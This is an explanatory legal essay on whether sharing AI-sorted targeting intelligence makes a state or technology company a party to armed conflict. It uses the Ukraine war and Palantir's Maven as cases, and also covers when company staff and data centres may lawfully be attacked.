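# Does supplying AI targeting intelligence to a belligerent make a state or company party to armed conflict?

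## What does it mean to be a party to an armed conflict?

Armies find many of their targets with outside help. Another state may share the coordinates of an air defence battery. A company may supply software that ranks targets, face recognition, cloud storage for surveillance data, or satellite links between headquarters and the front. AI targeting intelligence is information, produced or sorted with artificial intelligence (AI), that helps a force find, identify or rank targets.

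Such support can be closely tied to combat. *Neutrality and Inter-State Intelligence Sharing During International Armed Conflict* (Coventry, 2024) cites press reports that an online portal gave Ukraine details of Russian positions within 30 minutes to an hour of the United States receiving them. According to these reports, by February 2023 Ukraine almost never fired its American-made HIMARS rockets without detailed coordinates from US military personnel.

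Governments that give this kind of help usually insist that they are not at war. The legal question is whether the supplier has become a party to the conflict, meaning one of the sides under international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict regardless of who started it. Commentators often use "co-belligerent" as a synonym for "party". The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 uses the term but does not define it. Being a party differs from being "at war" in the traditional sense, but Wentker argues in *At war?* that much of the law of armed conflict still depends on who is a party.

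### The two kinds of armed conflict

Party status depends on the facts. A declaration of war still triggers the Geneva Conventions of 1949, but their drafters chose the broader phrase "armed conflict" so that a government could not avoid the rules by calling its war a police action. No central authority classifies conflicts, so each side has to do it for itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which states have charged with spreading knowledge of IHL, also makes its own assessment. The ICRC's *How is the term “armed conflict” defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024) contains its current method.

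An international armed conflict is a resort to armed force between states, a definition from the 1995 *Tadić* decision of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In the ICRC's view there is no minimum intensity, so a minor skirmish can be enough, and so can an attack that the victim never answers. The force must be hostile, which rules out mistakes and soldiers acting beyond their authority, and it must be attributable to a state. Selling or donating military equipment to a belligerent does not start an international armed conflict. The law is unsettled on cyber operations that disable digital systems without causing physical damage.

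A non-international armed conflict pits a state against an organised armed group, or such groups against each other, and the threshold is higher than for an international conflict. The group must be organised enough to sustain military operations and make its members comply with IHL. Evidence of this might be a command structure, a headquarters, access to weapons and recruits, or the ability to negotiate a ceasefire. The violence must also be sufficiently intense, which the ICRC judges by factors such as the number and length of clashes, the weapons used, the casualties and the number of civilians fleeing. A single use of force is extremely unlikely to suffice. Of the more than 120 armed conflicts the ICRC counted in 2024, around 100 were non-international.

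The same fighting can involve both international and non-international armed conflict. If a state bombs an armed group on another state's territory without that state's consent, the ICRC considers the two states to be in an international conflict, even if the attacker says it is fighting only the group. If a state equips and finances a group that is fighting another state, and also helps plan the group's military activity, it has overall control of the group and the conflict is between the two states.

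In an international conflict, very little force is needed, so the argument is over whether supplying intelligence counts as taking part in the use of force at all. In a non-international conflict, a state that supplies only intelligence may never exchange fire with the armed group and so never reach the required intensity on its own. Under the ICRC's support-based approach, a direct and effective contribution to the collective conduct of hostilities is enough to make that state a party.

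### What party status changes

Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, describes party status as a "choice of law" question because it determines which body of law applies. He sets out the consequences in the Lieber Institute's *Are We at War?* (2022). The adversary may attack the new party's military personnel as combatants and its military assets as military objectives, without having to show that a particular soldier or aircraft was involved in the support. The new party's captured soldiers are protected as prisoners of war, a status that exists only in international conflicts. IHL binds the new party's own operations in the conflict. The new party also loses its neutrality towards the adversary, along with benefits such as the protection of its maritime commerce.

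Pausing the data feed would not necessarily end a state's co-party status. According to the Lieber Institute's *Joining in Wars*, that status lasts until the state no longer meets the legal criteria and the change has become reasonably stable and permanent. Governments supporting Ukraine have consistently tied their political red lines to the threshold for co-party status.

Party status does not settle whether the war, or the support, is lawful. The rules on when a state may resort to force come largely from the UN Charter, and the ICRC keeps them strictly apart from IHL, which protects the victims of a conflict regardless of who started it. For example, if Germany or Poland became a party alongside Ukraine, its bases would be military objectives under IHL. But according to the analysis in *The EU and Its Member States at War in Ukraine?* (Hofer, 2023), a Russian attack on forces there would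 still be an unlawful use of force under the Charter.

### Neutrality

Neutrality is an older, separate body of law for states that stay outside an international armed conflict. States last codified it in 1907, in Hague Conventions V and XIII. The *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907) makes neutral territory inviolable. In return, a neutral state must not let belligerents move troops or munitions across its land, or set up a wireless station there to communicate with their forces. The *Convention Concerning the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers in Naval War* (1907) forbids the neutral state itself to supply a belligerent, directly or indirectly, with warships, ammunition or "war material of any kind whatever". Neither treaty mentions intelligence, but Hofer includes it among the kinds of help that a neutral state must withhold.

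The rules for private business are much looser. A neutral state need not stop its companies from exporting arms or anything else useful to an army. It also need not restrict a belligerent's use of telegraph cables or wireless equipment, whether the state or a company owns them. Any restriction it does impose must apply equally to both sides. Cloud services and satellite links look like the modern equivalent. The analogy is weaker for software that picks out targets, because a telegraph company only carried its customers' messages.

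Lawyers disagree about how much of this survived the UN Charter of 1945. When states drew up the Hague rules, they were free to go to war, so the law had no reason to distinguish an aggressor from its victim. Under the doctrine of qualified neutrality, a state may now favour a victim of aggression and still be neutral. Robert Jackson, then US Attorney General, used this doctrine to defend American aid to Britain in 1941, and the US military's law of war manual still contains it. A more radical view is that neutrality has become optional under the Charter, so a state may instead choose "non-belligerency", a status between neutrality and being a party to the war. Italy declared itself non-belligerent in 2003 while supporting the US invasion of Iraq.

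The objection to both doctrines is that state practice does not support them. Hofer cites several specialists who hold that neutrality is still obligatory for every state outside an international conflict. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a prominent critic of qualified neutrality, reversed his position when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, for reasons that Hofer finds unclear. Van Steenberghe (2023), in *Military Assistance to Ukraine*, thinks that a new customary rule may be emerging, and notes that no state apart from Switzerland, not even Russia, has described the aid to Ukraine as a breach of impartiality. But custom also requires states to believe that they are acting on a legal right, and Ukraine's supporters have not expressly claimed one under qualified neutrality. The doctrine therefore seems to be, at most, an emerging rule. Coventry goes further on intelligence, finding that publicly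 known practice has rarely followed the strict rules, which he regards as a relic of the nineteenth century.

Even on the strict view, breaching neutrality does not by itself make a state a party. A neutral state's duty to abstain covers massive loans and the training of troops, neither of which is fighting. Treating every breach as entry into the war would defeat the purpose of neutrality law, which is to stop wars from spreading. The injured belligerent may take countermeasures, meaning retaliation that would otherwise be unlawful. Van Steenberghe argues that these can no longer include force, because giving military aid to a state's enemy is not an armed attack on that state.

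A minority of scholars would use a different test. Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith proposed in 2005 that "systematic or substantial" breaches of neutrality make a state a co-belligerent. Hofer believes that Western support for Ukraine as a whole has reached that level, and asks how states can be outside a war that Ukraine could not sustain without them. She reports Schmitt's answer, which is to look at the underlying acts, because supplying materiel does not in itself make a state a co-belligerent. His position is easier to reconcile with the ICRC's rule on arms sales and donations. A test based on volume would also leave governments unsure which shipment had made them a party to the war.

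### Collective self-defence

Whether support is lawful depends heavily on whom it helps. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of collective self-defence, under which a state may use force to help another that has suffered an armed attack. The victim must acknowledge the attack and ask for help, and less coercive means must be unavailable. Van Steenberghe considers these conditions met in Ukraine's case. A state that helps the aggressor cannot rely on this right.

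A supplier needs this justification only if its support is itself a use of force. In the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that the United States had used force against Nicaragua by arming and training the contra rebels, but that not all of its assistance to them was necessarily a use of force. Van Steenberghe doubts that this reasoning applies to assistance given to a state rather than to rebels. Hofer agrees with those who think it does, because the ban on force applies between states in any event. Views differ less on targeting intelligence. Van Steenberghe accepts that telling Ukraine about a specific Russian target so that Ukrainian forces can destroy it would arguably be a use of force. Schmitt believes that providing operational and tactical intelligence is usually a use of force when the recipient uses it in attacks.

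If passing on coordinates is a use of force, the state that passes them has probably become a party to the conflict. Van Steenberghe suggests this is why Western governments speak of Ukraine's right of self-defence but do not expressly invoke Article 51 for themselves.

The same difficulty affects self-defence as an excuse for breaching neutrality. Some scholars base this excuse on Article 21 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a 2001 text by the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law. Under Article 21, self-defence can excuse otherwise wrongful conduct. Van Steenberghe objects that the excuse applies only to states that use force, and that those states are belligerents, so they have no neutrality to breach. On his view, a state whose help falls short of force needs some other ground. It could invoke qualified neutrality, or countermeasures on behalf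 of the victim, though the Commission left open whether such countermeasures are lawful.

### Complicity and the duty to ensure respect for IHL

A state can be responsible for helping its partner break the law without being a party to the conflict. The general rule is Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the ICJ has recognised as customary law. Under the rule, as set out in *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law* (Milanovic, 2021), a state must aid or assist another in a wrongful act, and the usual formulations require a significant or material contribution. The assisting state must know the circumstances that make the act wrongful, and the act must be one that would also be wrongful if the assisting state committed it. The assisting state is then responsible for its own assistance, not for the partner's act.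 Milanovic sees little doubt that intelligence can qualify as assistance.

The mental element is the contested part. The text of Article 16 requires only knowledge, but the Commission's official commentary adds that the state must give the help "with a view to facilitating" the wrongful act. Suppose a state tells its partner where a building is, knowing that the partner will bomb it unlawfully, but wants only to preserve the alliance. That state is complicit under the text but may not be under a strict reading of the commentary. Milanovic takes a middle position and would accept direct intent, indirect intent (roughly, knowing that the wrong will follow without desiring it) or wilful blindness.

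Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions adds a duty specific to IHL: states undertake "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions in all circumstances. The ICRC reads this duty broadly in its 2025 commentary, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Key Common Provisions and Protection of Civilians in the 2025 Commentary* summarises. On its reading, states must not help others to violate the Conventions, and must take whatever reasonable steps they can to prevent or stop such violations. How much a state must do depends on its knowledge, influence and capacity. States that provide weapons, training or intelligence should assess the risk of violations. Milanovic finds that complicity rules within IHL are wider than Article 16, because they cover help to armed groups as well as to states, and because for serious violations a state may be at fault merely for taking the risk.

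### When a company's acts count as a state's

Private companies supply much of this technology, and their acts are not ordinarily those of their home state. Article 8 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) treats private conduct as a state's own if it is carried out on that state's instructions or under its direction or control. A government that instructed a firm to locate targets for an ally would meet this test, but one that merely licensed the firm's exports ordinarily would not. Under the same article, engineers who work under the direction of the army that bought their software may be acting for that army's state, wherever their employer is based.

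A private sale therefore does not ordinarily make the seller's state a party. The sale is not the state's act, and in the ICRC's view even a sale by the state itself would not start an international conflict. Neutrality law also does not oblige the state to prevent the export. The state remains answerable under Article 16 and common Article 1 for its own decisions, such as granting an export licence.

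Separate tests apply to the company's staff and property. Civilians lose their protection from attack for as long as they participate directly in hostilities. An object becomes a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage at the time.

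## When does sharing targeting intelligence make a state a party?

No treaty sets out when helping one side makes the helper a party to the conflict. The best-known test is the support-based approach, which the ICRC designed for non-international conflicts. Scholars writing about Ukraine have borrowed from it, narrowed it or rejected its logic.

### The ICRC's support-based approach

On the traditional view, a supporting state becomes a party only if its own clashes with the armed group are intense enough to count as an armed conflict. The ICRC objects that a state below this threshold may in effect be taking part in the fighting while escaping a party's obligations and claiming protection from direct attack.

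Van Steenberghe and Lesaffre (2019) explain in *The ICRC’s ‘support-based approach’* that, oddly, the traditional view would technically make the supporter's soldiers civilians, whom the armed group could attack only while they were participating directly in hostilities. Under the ICRC's approach, the group may target them at any time, and the whole law of non-international armed conflict binds their government. Van Steenberghe and Lesaffre suggest that this prospect might discourage outside powers from intervening.

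The ICRC's 2024 paper sets three conditions, all of which must be met:

- A non-international conflict is already under way in the territory where the supporter intervenes.
- The supporter takes actions related to the conduct of hostilities in the context of that conflict.
- The supporter's military operations objectively support one of the parties, in particular by pooling and mobilising military resources with it.

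International organisations and multinational forces must also have officially decided to support that party. In 2015 the ICRC required such a decision from individual states too, and described its criteria as a way to establish "genuine belligerent intent". The current criteria rely more on what the supporter visibly does.

Support counts only if it directly affects the enemy's ability to carry out military operations, so merely helping the recipient build up its capabilities is not enough. Examples of direct support given by the ICRC lawyer Tristan Ferraro include carrying troops to the front line, helping to plan operations, and "the provision of intelligence used immediately in the conduct of hostilities". The support need not cause harm by itself, as long as it is an integral part of a specific operation that does. Van Steenberghe and Lesaffre read the approach as excluding general intelligence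 with no link to a particular attack.

The ICRC repeated the test in its 2025 commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention. The supporter must make a "direct and effective contribution", and it must be "objectively evident" that it is pooling resources or coordinating actions with a party against a common enemy. In *If it ain’t broke, don’t fix it*, Fortin finds the reference to pooling puzzling because it suggests building up a partner's capacity, which the ICRC says is not enough. The test also covers "coordinating actions", which partly answers her objection, since a state can coordinate a strike without pooling anything. She also could not tell from the commentary's footnotes whether the position rests on state practice, and that doubt is harder to answer.

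The approach applies directly when the opponent is an armed group. If the war between Israel and Hamas is a non-international conflict, a state that sent Israel the positions of Hamas fighters for immediate strikes would become a party to it.

### Does the test work between states?

The main difficulty in applying the ICRC's test to Ukraine's supporters is that Russia and Ukraine are both states. The test fills a gap left by the intensity threshold, and in the ICRC's view, conflicts between states have no such threshold.

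The ICRC has said little about extending the test to support between states. Cordula Droege and David Tuck, two ICRC lawyers writing in a personal capacity in 2017, wrote only that "similar reasoning could apply". Their example was a coalition whose members pool their military capacities, which would create an international conflict "if it amounts to a resort to armed force". That condition leaves open whether sharing intelligence is a resort to force.

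The 2024 paper does not apply the support-based approach to international conflicts. It states that such a conflict exists when a state is in fact involved in military operations or other hostile actions against another state, for example by neutralising its personnel or "hampering its military operations". Locating a target for someone else's missile could fit this description, but the passage does not mention intelligence.

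There is still a good argument for extending the test. Wentker, Jackson and Hill-Cawthorne (2024), in *Identifying co-parties to armed conflict in international law*, point out that some acts, such as providing targeting intelligence for an airstrike, form part of the hostilities once a war is under way even though they might not be enough to start one. They think it would be strange to require a state joining an existing war to do something that would have started a new one. They also cite state practice. In 2003 the United States regarded Kuwait and Qatar as co-belligerents against Iraq, although neither had used force itself, partly because they had let American forces attack from their territory.

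### The scholars' tests

Christopher Greenwood, a former ICJ judge, took the narrowest view of intelligence sharing in a 2008 handbook. He accepted that support is an act of war if it is closely related in space and time to measures that harm the adversary, but he excluded financial, political and intelligence support. Excluding intelligence is hard to reconcile with his general rule, because coordinates that gunners use within the hour are closely related to the harm.

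Julia Grignon reaches a similar result in a 2022 brief for IRSEM, a French military research institute. She argues that financing, arming, training or providing intelligence to another state does not make a state a party, but taking part in planning and supervising the other state's operations does. She bases this distinction on the "overall control" test in *Tadić*, which concerned a state's relationship with an armed group. Writing for the Lieber Institute, Schmitt warns against relying on that test here, since the United States plainly does not control Ukraine's forces.

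Schmitt keeps Greenwood's requirement of directness but drops the exclusion for intelligence. He would weigh four factors:

- whether the supporter intends to contribute to specific operations
- how much the support benefits those operations
- how integral it is to them
- how soon the recipient uses it

Under a test Schmitt proposes, a state becomes a party to the conflict if it gives Ukrainian forces intelligence that precisely locates a Russian target, or tactical intelligence that lets them quickly avoid a specific Russian strike. Sharing information about the enemy's overall intentions or the morale of its troops is not enough. Schmitt says that states have not agreed on any test.

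Under Wentker's two criteria, a supporter becomes a party if its contribution is directly connected to harm to the adversary and it coordinates closely enough with its partner to have a role in deciding how their joint operations are conducted. The supporter must know the relevant facts but need not intend to become a party. Wentker's 2024 paper with Jackson and Hill-Cawthorne loosens the second criterion, requiring only "some degree of cooperation or coordination", and treats locating and verifying a specific target as enough to meet both. Real-time delivery of intelligence is useful evidence but is neither necessary nor sufficient.

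In *Intelligence Sharing and Ukraine*, Marchant writes that Marko Milanovic also distinguishes between types of intelligence. She reads both him and Schmitt as accepting that a state sharing intelligence could at some point become a party.

Orakhelashvili, in *Legal arguments and political cost*, rejects this reasoning. In his view, a state becomes a party only once it has used force itself and its organs or armed forces are in an actual military confrontation with the enemy. Anything less is assistance, for which the state may be responsible as an accomplice. He objects that phrases such as "some degree" of coordination provide no standard for judging the facts, and that the criteria rest mostly on academic writing.

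His criticism of the vague wording is fair, but his own rule conflicts with the ICRC's view that even an unanswered attack starts an international conflict. It also seems to let a state select another army's targets for years while the state's own officers remain protected from attack as civilians.

Schmitt's treatment of warnings is open to a different objection. A warning that lets a crew move its launcher out of danger helps Ukraine, but it does not harm Russia the way a strike does. Wentker and his colleagues also count intelligence that enables a partner to disrupt a specific attack. If warnings are enough, a state could become a party just by helping its partner take cover, which is hard to reconcile with a test based on harm to the adversary.

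### Four examples

The tests agree about the most general kinds of help and mostly agree about the most specific, but they disagree about the kinds in between. In the table, "inferred" marks a result that comes from applying a test to facts its proponents did not discuss.

| Test | General order of battle | Identity and position of the *Moskva* | Continuous AI-sorted target feed | Programming a missile's route |
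|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC, by analogy | No (inferred) | Yes, if used immediately (inferred) | Yes, if used immediately to strike (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Greenwood | No | No | No | Probably yes (inferred) |
| Grignon | No | No | No, unless the supplier helps to plan or supervise attacks (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Schmitt | No | Only if the US intended to help an attack or avert one | Yes, if it gives precise locations for attacks (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
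| Wentker | No | Good case, taken with other US intelligence | Yes, if it locates specific targets (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Orakhelashvili | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Unclear (inferred) |

In April 2022, Ukrainian missiles sank the cruiser *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. According to press reports that Schmitt summarises, Ukraine had asked the United States about a ship, and the Americans identified it as the *Moskva* and confirmed its location. US officials said they had not known that Ukraine would attack and had no part in the decision. If so, Schmitt's test is not met, because the United States did not intend to help with an attack. Wentker considers the whole pattern of cooperation, including reports that US intelligence helped Ukraine kill Russian generals, and finds "a good case" that the United States met the conditions. He adds that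 outsiders cannot fully establish the facts.

Suppose AI software turns satellite images into a ranked list of launchers with coordinates, updates it all day, and leaves the choice of target to the recipient's officers. The supplier would have a weak argument that this is a routine service. Wentker and his colleagues say that routine intelligence under a standing agreement does not make a state a party, but they treat intelligence on specific targets differently, and regard regular deliveries of it as helpful evidence of party status.

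The supplier could also argue that it does not know which targets the recipient will strike. This argument is stronger under Schmitt's test, where the supplier's intention to contribute to specific operations matters. But a state that sends the coordinates of launchers to an artillery force presumably expects the force to fire at them.

A German case gives suppliers of intelligence some support. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed a bridge at Varvarin in Serbia, killing ten civilians, after the German air force had added it to a target list. As Marchant recounts, Germany's Constitutional Court held that German forces had not breached IHL, because listing the bridge was only a "temporary and abstract assessment". But the case concerned responsibility for a strike, not whether a state was a party to the conflict, and a list of possible targets is further removed from an attack than a live feed of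 positions.

A person who programs a missile's route is helping to carry out a particular attack, and arguably to plan it. This probably meets even Greenwood's and Grignon's standards, because it goes beyond supplying information. Under Orakhelashvili's approach, the result depends on who counts as the author of the attack.

### The United States and Ukraine

The United States quickly expanded its intelligence sharing with Ukraine in the first months of the war. *The United States and Allies Provide Military and Intelligence Support to Ukraine* (2022) cites press reports that the White House eased its rules on sharing intelligence in March 2022, after members of Congress complained that Ukraine was not getting real-time targeting data. By mid-April the United States was reportedly supplying targeting data for offensives to recapture territory in Donbas and Crimea. Officials debated internally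 whether supplying some weapons and intelligence would make the United States a co-belligerent.

In May 2022 the Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said that the United States did not provide the location of senior military leaders or take part in Ukraine's targeting decisions. He said Ukraine made those decisions itself after combining American intelligence with its own. That month The Moscow Times (2022), citing *The Washington Post*, reported that the United States prohibited sharing intelligence that would help Ukraine kill senior Russian officers or attack targets outside its borders.

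Kirby's argument is relevant to Wentker's coordination requirement, because a supplier with no say in the decisions looks less like a partner in the operation. The argument is less persuasive if Ukraine cannot act without the supplier's data, as the reports about its HIMARS launchers suggest. The prohibition on targets outside Ukraine may have reduced the risk of escalation, but it has little bearing on party status, because Schmitt's and Wentker's tests depend on the link to a particular attack, wherever the target is.

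Days after Presidents Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy clashed in the Oval Office on 28 February 2025, the White House froze weapons deliveries and all intelligence sharing to push Ukraine towards peace talks. Sharing resumed within about a week, according to Euromaidan Press' *US rebuilt full intelligence sharing with Ukraine*. One Ukrainian officer blamed the pause for hundreds of deaths. If the United States was already a party, such a short break probably would not have changed that.

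Livingstone (2026) reported in *‘Everybody loves a winner’* that intelligence sharing was back at full strength by August 2026, while Ukraine struck Russia's oil industry. Koshelenko (2026), in the Russian government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, quoted an article in *The Atlantic* in which American and Ukrainian sources said the United States was supplying targeting packages for Russian positions in Ukraine and energy infrastructure inside Russia. If the sources are right, the 2022 limit on targets outside Ukraine no longer applies, and the United States is doing what Schmitt and Wentker say can make a state a party to the conflict.

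The arrangement was under strain again by October. Zelenskyy said Ukraine had received no warning before Russia launched five ballistic missiles and more than 100 drones, while Trump insisted that the US was still sharing intelligence (Murdoch, 2026, *US continues sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Trump says amid Russia deal backlash*).

### Germany and the Taurus missile

Germany's debate has centred on Taurus, an air-launched cruise missile with a range of about 500 kilometres. Chancellor Olaf Scholz refused to send it to Ukraine, saying in February 2024 that German soldiers must at no point be linked to the targets it hits and that Germany could not do what Britain and France were doing on target control. He objected to German involvement in targeting more than to supplying the weapon, which fits the distinction most of the scholars draw.

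A few days later, Russian state media published a recording of German air force officers discussing whether the missile could destroy the Kerch bridge, which links Russia to occupied Crimea. The officers also considered how Germany might keep its soldiers out of mission planning, for example by training Ukrainians to do it or by working through the manufacturer. Training Ukrainians probably would not make Germany a party to the conflict. Working through the manufacturer might, because a company's actions can legally count as a state's own when it follows that state's instructions.

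Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor in May 2025, had supported sending Taurus when he was in opposition. That month he said that Ukraine's Western suppliers no longer limited how far it could fire their weapons. He promised German money for long-range weapons made in Ukraine but did not announce a delivery of Taurus. A Ukrainian-made missile would avoid Scholz's problem only if Ukraine could also find the targets and program the routes without German personnel.

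### Russia's claims

Since the first months of the war, Russia has accused Western states of joining it. In March 2022 President Vladimir Putin said any state imposing a no-fly zone would be participating in the conflict. In May 2022 a senior Russian lawmaker claimed that Washington was "essentially coordinating and developing military operations" and so taking part directly. Wentker notes that this reasoning resembles his own criteria. He also thinks the American denials imply that sufficiently specific intelligence could bring a state closer to being a party. Russia and the United States may therefore disagree more about the facts than about the law.

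Putin made a more technical argument in September 2024, when Ukraine was seeking permission to fire Western long-range missiles into Russia. He said that Ukraine could not use them without satellite data from NATO countries, and that only NATO personnel could program their flight paths. Permission, he argued, would therefore mean that NATO countries were at war with Russia. This argument is legally stronger than Russia's complaints about arms deliveries, because programming a route satisfies nearly every test. But it depends on Putin's claim that Ukrainians could not do the work themselves, since permission alone would not make NATO countries parties to the conflict.

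In November 2024, the United States allowed Ukraine to fire American ATACMS missiles into Russia, and Ukraine did so. Putin approved a revised nuclear doctrine that treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack. Russia then responded by firing a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, though Putin claimed a right to strike military facilities in countries that let Ukraine use their weapons against Russia.

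## When may a technology company's staff or data centres be attacked?

Even if a supplier's home state stays out of the war, an adversary could have three legal grounds for striking the supplier itself: the company is a party to the conflict, its employees are taking part in the fighting, or its property is a military objective.

### Can a company be a party?

A company cannot be a party to an international armed conflict, because such conflicts are by definition between states (Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025, *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations*).

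In non-international conflicts, by contrast, a private company can be a party if it meets the same criteria as other organised groups, as the ICRC confirms in paragraph 525 of its 2025 commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention. Fortin calls this addition "hugely significant", partly because lawyers have been unsure whether and how IHL binds companies. The ICRC had already raised the theoretical possibility for private military companies in *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, its 2009 guidance on when civilians lose their protection.

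An ordinary software supplier would not count as an organised armed group, because it has no forces to command. A large technology firm may still have other signs of one, which include logistics, discipline and the ability to speak with one voice, according to Opinio Juris' *Status of Private Military Companies Personnel Under IHL* (2023). A company that fields its own fighters, as Russia's Wagner Group did, is a much more plausible candidate.

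To become a party, a sufficiently organised company would still have to fight at the required intensity or, under the support-based approach, contribute directly to another party's hostilities. A firm that streams coordinates to an army fighting rebels might well make such a contribution, so the organisation requirement is the main barrier to its becoming a party. If it did become one, IHL would bind the company itself. Greipl and colleagues explain that, at present, IHL in principle binds a technology company's staff but not the company.

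### When do employees lose their protection?

Technology workers are civilians unless they belong to a party's fighting forces, so their protection depends on whether they are participating directly in hostilities. No treaty defines direct participation. Under the ICRC's guidance, an act must meet three criteria:

- Threshold of harm: the act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction to protected people or objects.
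- Direct causation: the act causes that harm in one causal step, or is an integral part of a concrete and coordinated operation that does.
- Belligerent nexus: the act is specifically designed to cause the harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another.

The guidance is not binding. Schmitt, who took part in the expert meetings behind it, recalls that a significant number of the experts asked the ICRC to remove their names. Courts and military manuals have nevertheless cited it, and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential study of the law on cyber operations, reports that its experts generally agreed with the three criteria.

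For technology staff, the hardest criterion is usually direct causation. Designing, producing and transporting weapons is normally too remote, because it only builds up the capacity to do harm. The test does not depend on whether a contribution is indispensable. Supplying food to an army is not direct participation, even though the army cannot fight without it. One of several lookouts at an ambush is participating directly even if the others could have managed alone. People can also participate directly from a distance. In a drone strike, the ICRC counts the remote operators, the people marking the target, the aircrews collecting data and the radio operators as direct participants.

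Civilians lose protection from attack only "for such time" as they participate directly in hostilities. For remote work, this covers the act itself and any preparation that is an integral part of it, so someone who sends coordinates from a desk regains protection when the task is over. Critics call this a "revolving door", but the ICRC defends it because past conduct does not reliably predict what a civilian will do next. An attacker who is in doubt must presume that the person is protected.

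A contractor whom a state has absorbed into its armed forces does not regain civilian protection between acts of direct participation in hostilities, so the enemy may attack that person at any time. This can happen without formal enlistment if the contractor takes on a continuous combat function, meaning a lasting role that involves direct participation.

### Is it enough that the work is important?

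Schmitt (2010), in *Deconstructing Direct Participation in Hostilities*, argues that the ICRC's threshold for direct participation is too narrow because it counts only harm to the enemy. He would also count acts that strengthen one's own side, such as repairing a damaged runway at a forward airfield. Providing software that helps an army see the battlefield would easily meet this broader threshold, but the act would still need a close enough causal link to the benefit. Schmitt notes that the experts generally agreed that munitions workers are not direct participants.

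Schmitt judges that link by "the criticality of the act to the direct application of violence". Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon, a doctoral candidate at Newcastle University, discusses his test in Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026), which analyses the legal status of employees at Palantir, an American data analytics company. Schmitt has used the test to argue that the Iranian nuclear scientists Israel targeted in 2025 may have been direct participants, since some weapons matter far more than others. Some of the ICRC's own experts had similar doubts about extreme cases, such as nuclear weapons scientists in the Second World War.

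Nils Melzer, who wrote the ICRC's guidance, warns that loose limits lead to "overly broad targeting policies, error, arbitrariness and abuse". His warning is especially relevant to AI because companies advertise how much armies depend on their products, and an attacker could use this marketing as evidence that the staff are critical. Schmitt's test is also hard to reconcile with the agreement on munitions workers, because an army needs shells to keep firing but can usually go back to slower methods if it loses its targeting software.

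### Three employees

An engineer who maintains a general data platform used by both hospitals and armies remains protected from attack. Greipl and colleagues compare making and selling cyber tools to making and selling munitions, and conclude that neither is direct participation in hostilities. The engineer might lose protection for a few hours if they repaired a fault so that a particular strike could go ahead.

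An analyst who sends coordinates to a unit that is about to fire is participating directly in hostilities. The ICRC's examples include identifying targets and passing tactical intelligence to attacking forces. Its experts discussed a woman who repeatedly looked into a building where troops were sheltering and indicated their position to the attackers, and compared her to a "fire control system". The analyst is still participating directly if an officer takes the final decision or if software found the target first. Adding a location to a database for possible future use is much further from an attack, but the enemy will rarely know which of the two an analyst is doing.

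The difficult case is an engineer embedded with a military unit who configures target selection for a campaign already under way. Palantir's "forward deployed engineers" are civilians who work closely with clients to set up systems such as Maven, which the US military uses to analyse data and identify targets. According to press reports based on unnamed sources, Palantir's systems helped identify potential targets in the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026. Palantir says that Maven "does not make lethal decisions" and that humans choose and approve the targets. That does little to protect the engineers, since the people who mark targets for a drone do not take the final decision either.

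Keskin Kalyon accepts that most of Palantir's employees are protected from attack. But she argues that an engineer who helps operate Maven in the campaign against Iran may be participating directly in hostilities without knowing when or where any strike will happen. In her view, the relevant operation can be the whole targeting campaign, with the engineer's work an integral part of it. She relies on Melzer's example of a trainer, who may be a direct participant without knowing exactly when or where the trainees will act.

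Melzer's example does not support treating a whole campaign as a single operation. The trainer in it prepares people for an operation that someone has already decided on, whereas a campaign consists of many operations, most of which nobody has planned when the engineer does the work. The ICRC's guidance expressly excludes preparing "a general campaign of unspecified operations" from direct participation in hostilities. Treating the campaign as one operation would also defeat the time limit, because the engineer could be a lawful target for months, including while asleep or on leave.

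But the guidance does not require a known target. Loading bombs onto an aircraft for an attack is direct participation even if the aircraft leaves the next day and the crew chooses the target in flight. An engineer who sets the selection rules for tonight's strikes resembles the person loading the bombs, while one who improves the software's accuracy for the whole campaign is closer to a munitions worker. If an engineer configures strikes day after day as part of a military unit, the better argument is that the engineer has a continuous combat function. This argument covers Keskin Kalyon's strongest case without broadening the definition of an operation. The attacker would still need evidence about that particular engineer.

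Meeting the nexus requirement also requires evidence about individuals. A chief executive's boasts about helping the military may show what the company intends, but that intent cannot be imputed to an employee who maintains its healthcare software. Cybersecurity staff may not know whether they are defending a power company against criminals or a hostile army. Defending a military network, however, could amount to direct participation.

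Keskin Kalyon considers only employees in states that are already parties to the conflict. An attack on someone in any other state would also have to comply with the UN Charter's strict limits on force.

### When is a data centre a military objective?

A data centre is a civilian object unless it qualifies as a military objective, which requires that it make an effective contribution to military action and that attacking it offer a definite military advantage. Schmitt and Klonowska apply this test in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. The result depends on how armed forces use the particular building, or plan to use it, not on whether its owner has a military contract. A centre makes an effective contribution if it processes military intelligence or runs military AI. Storing the personnel records of civilian park rangers is not enough, nor is a company's having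 trained a model there before the war.

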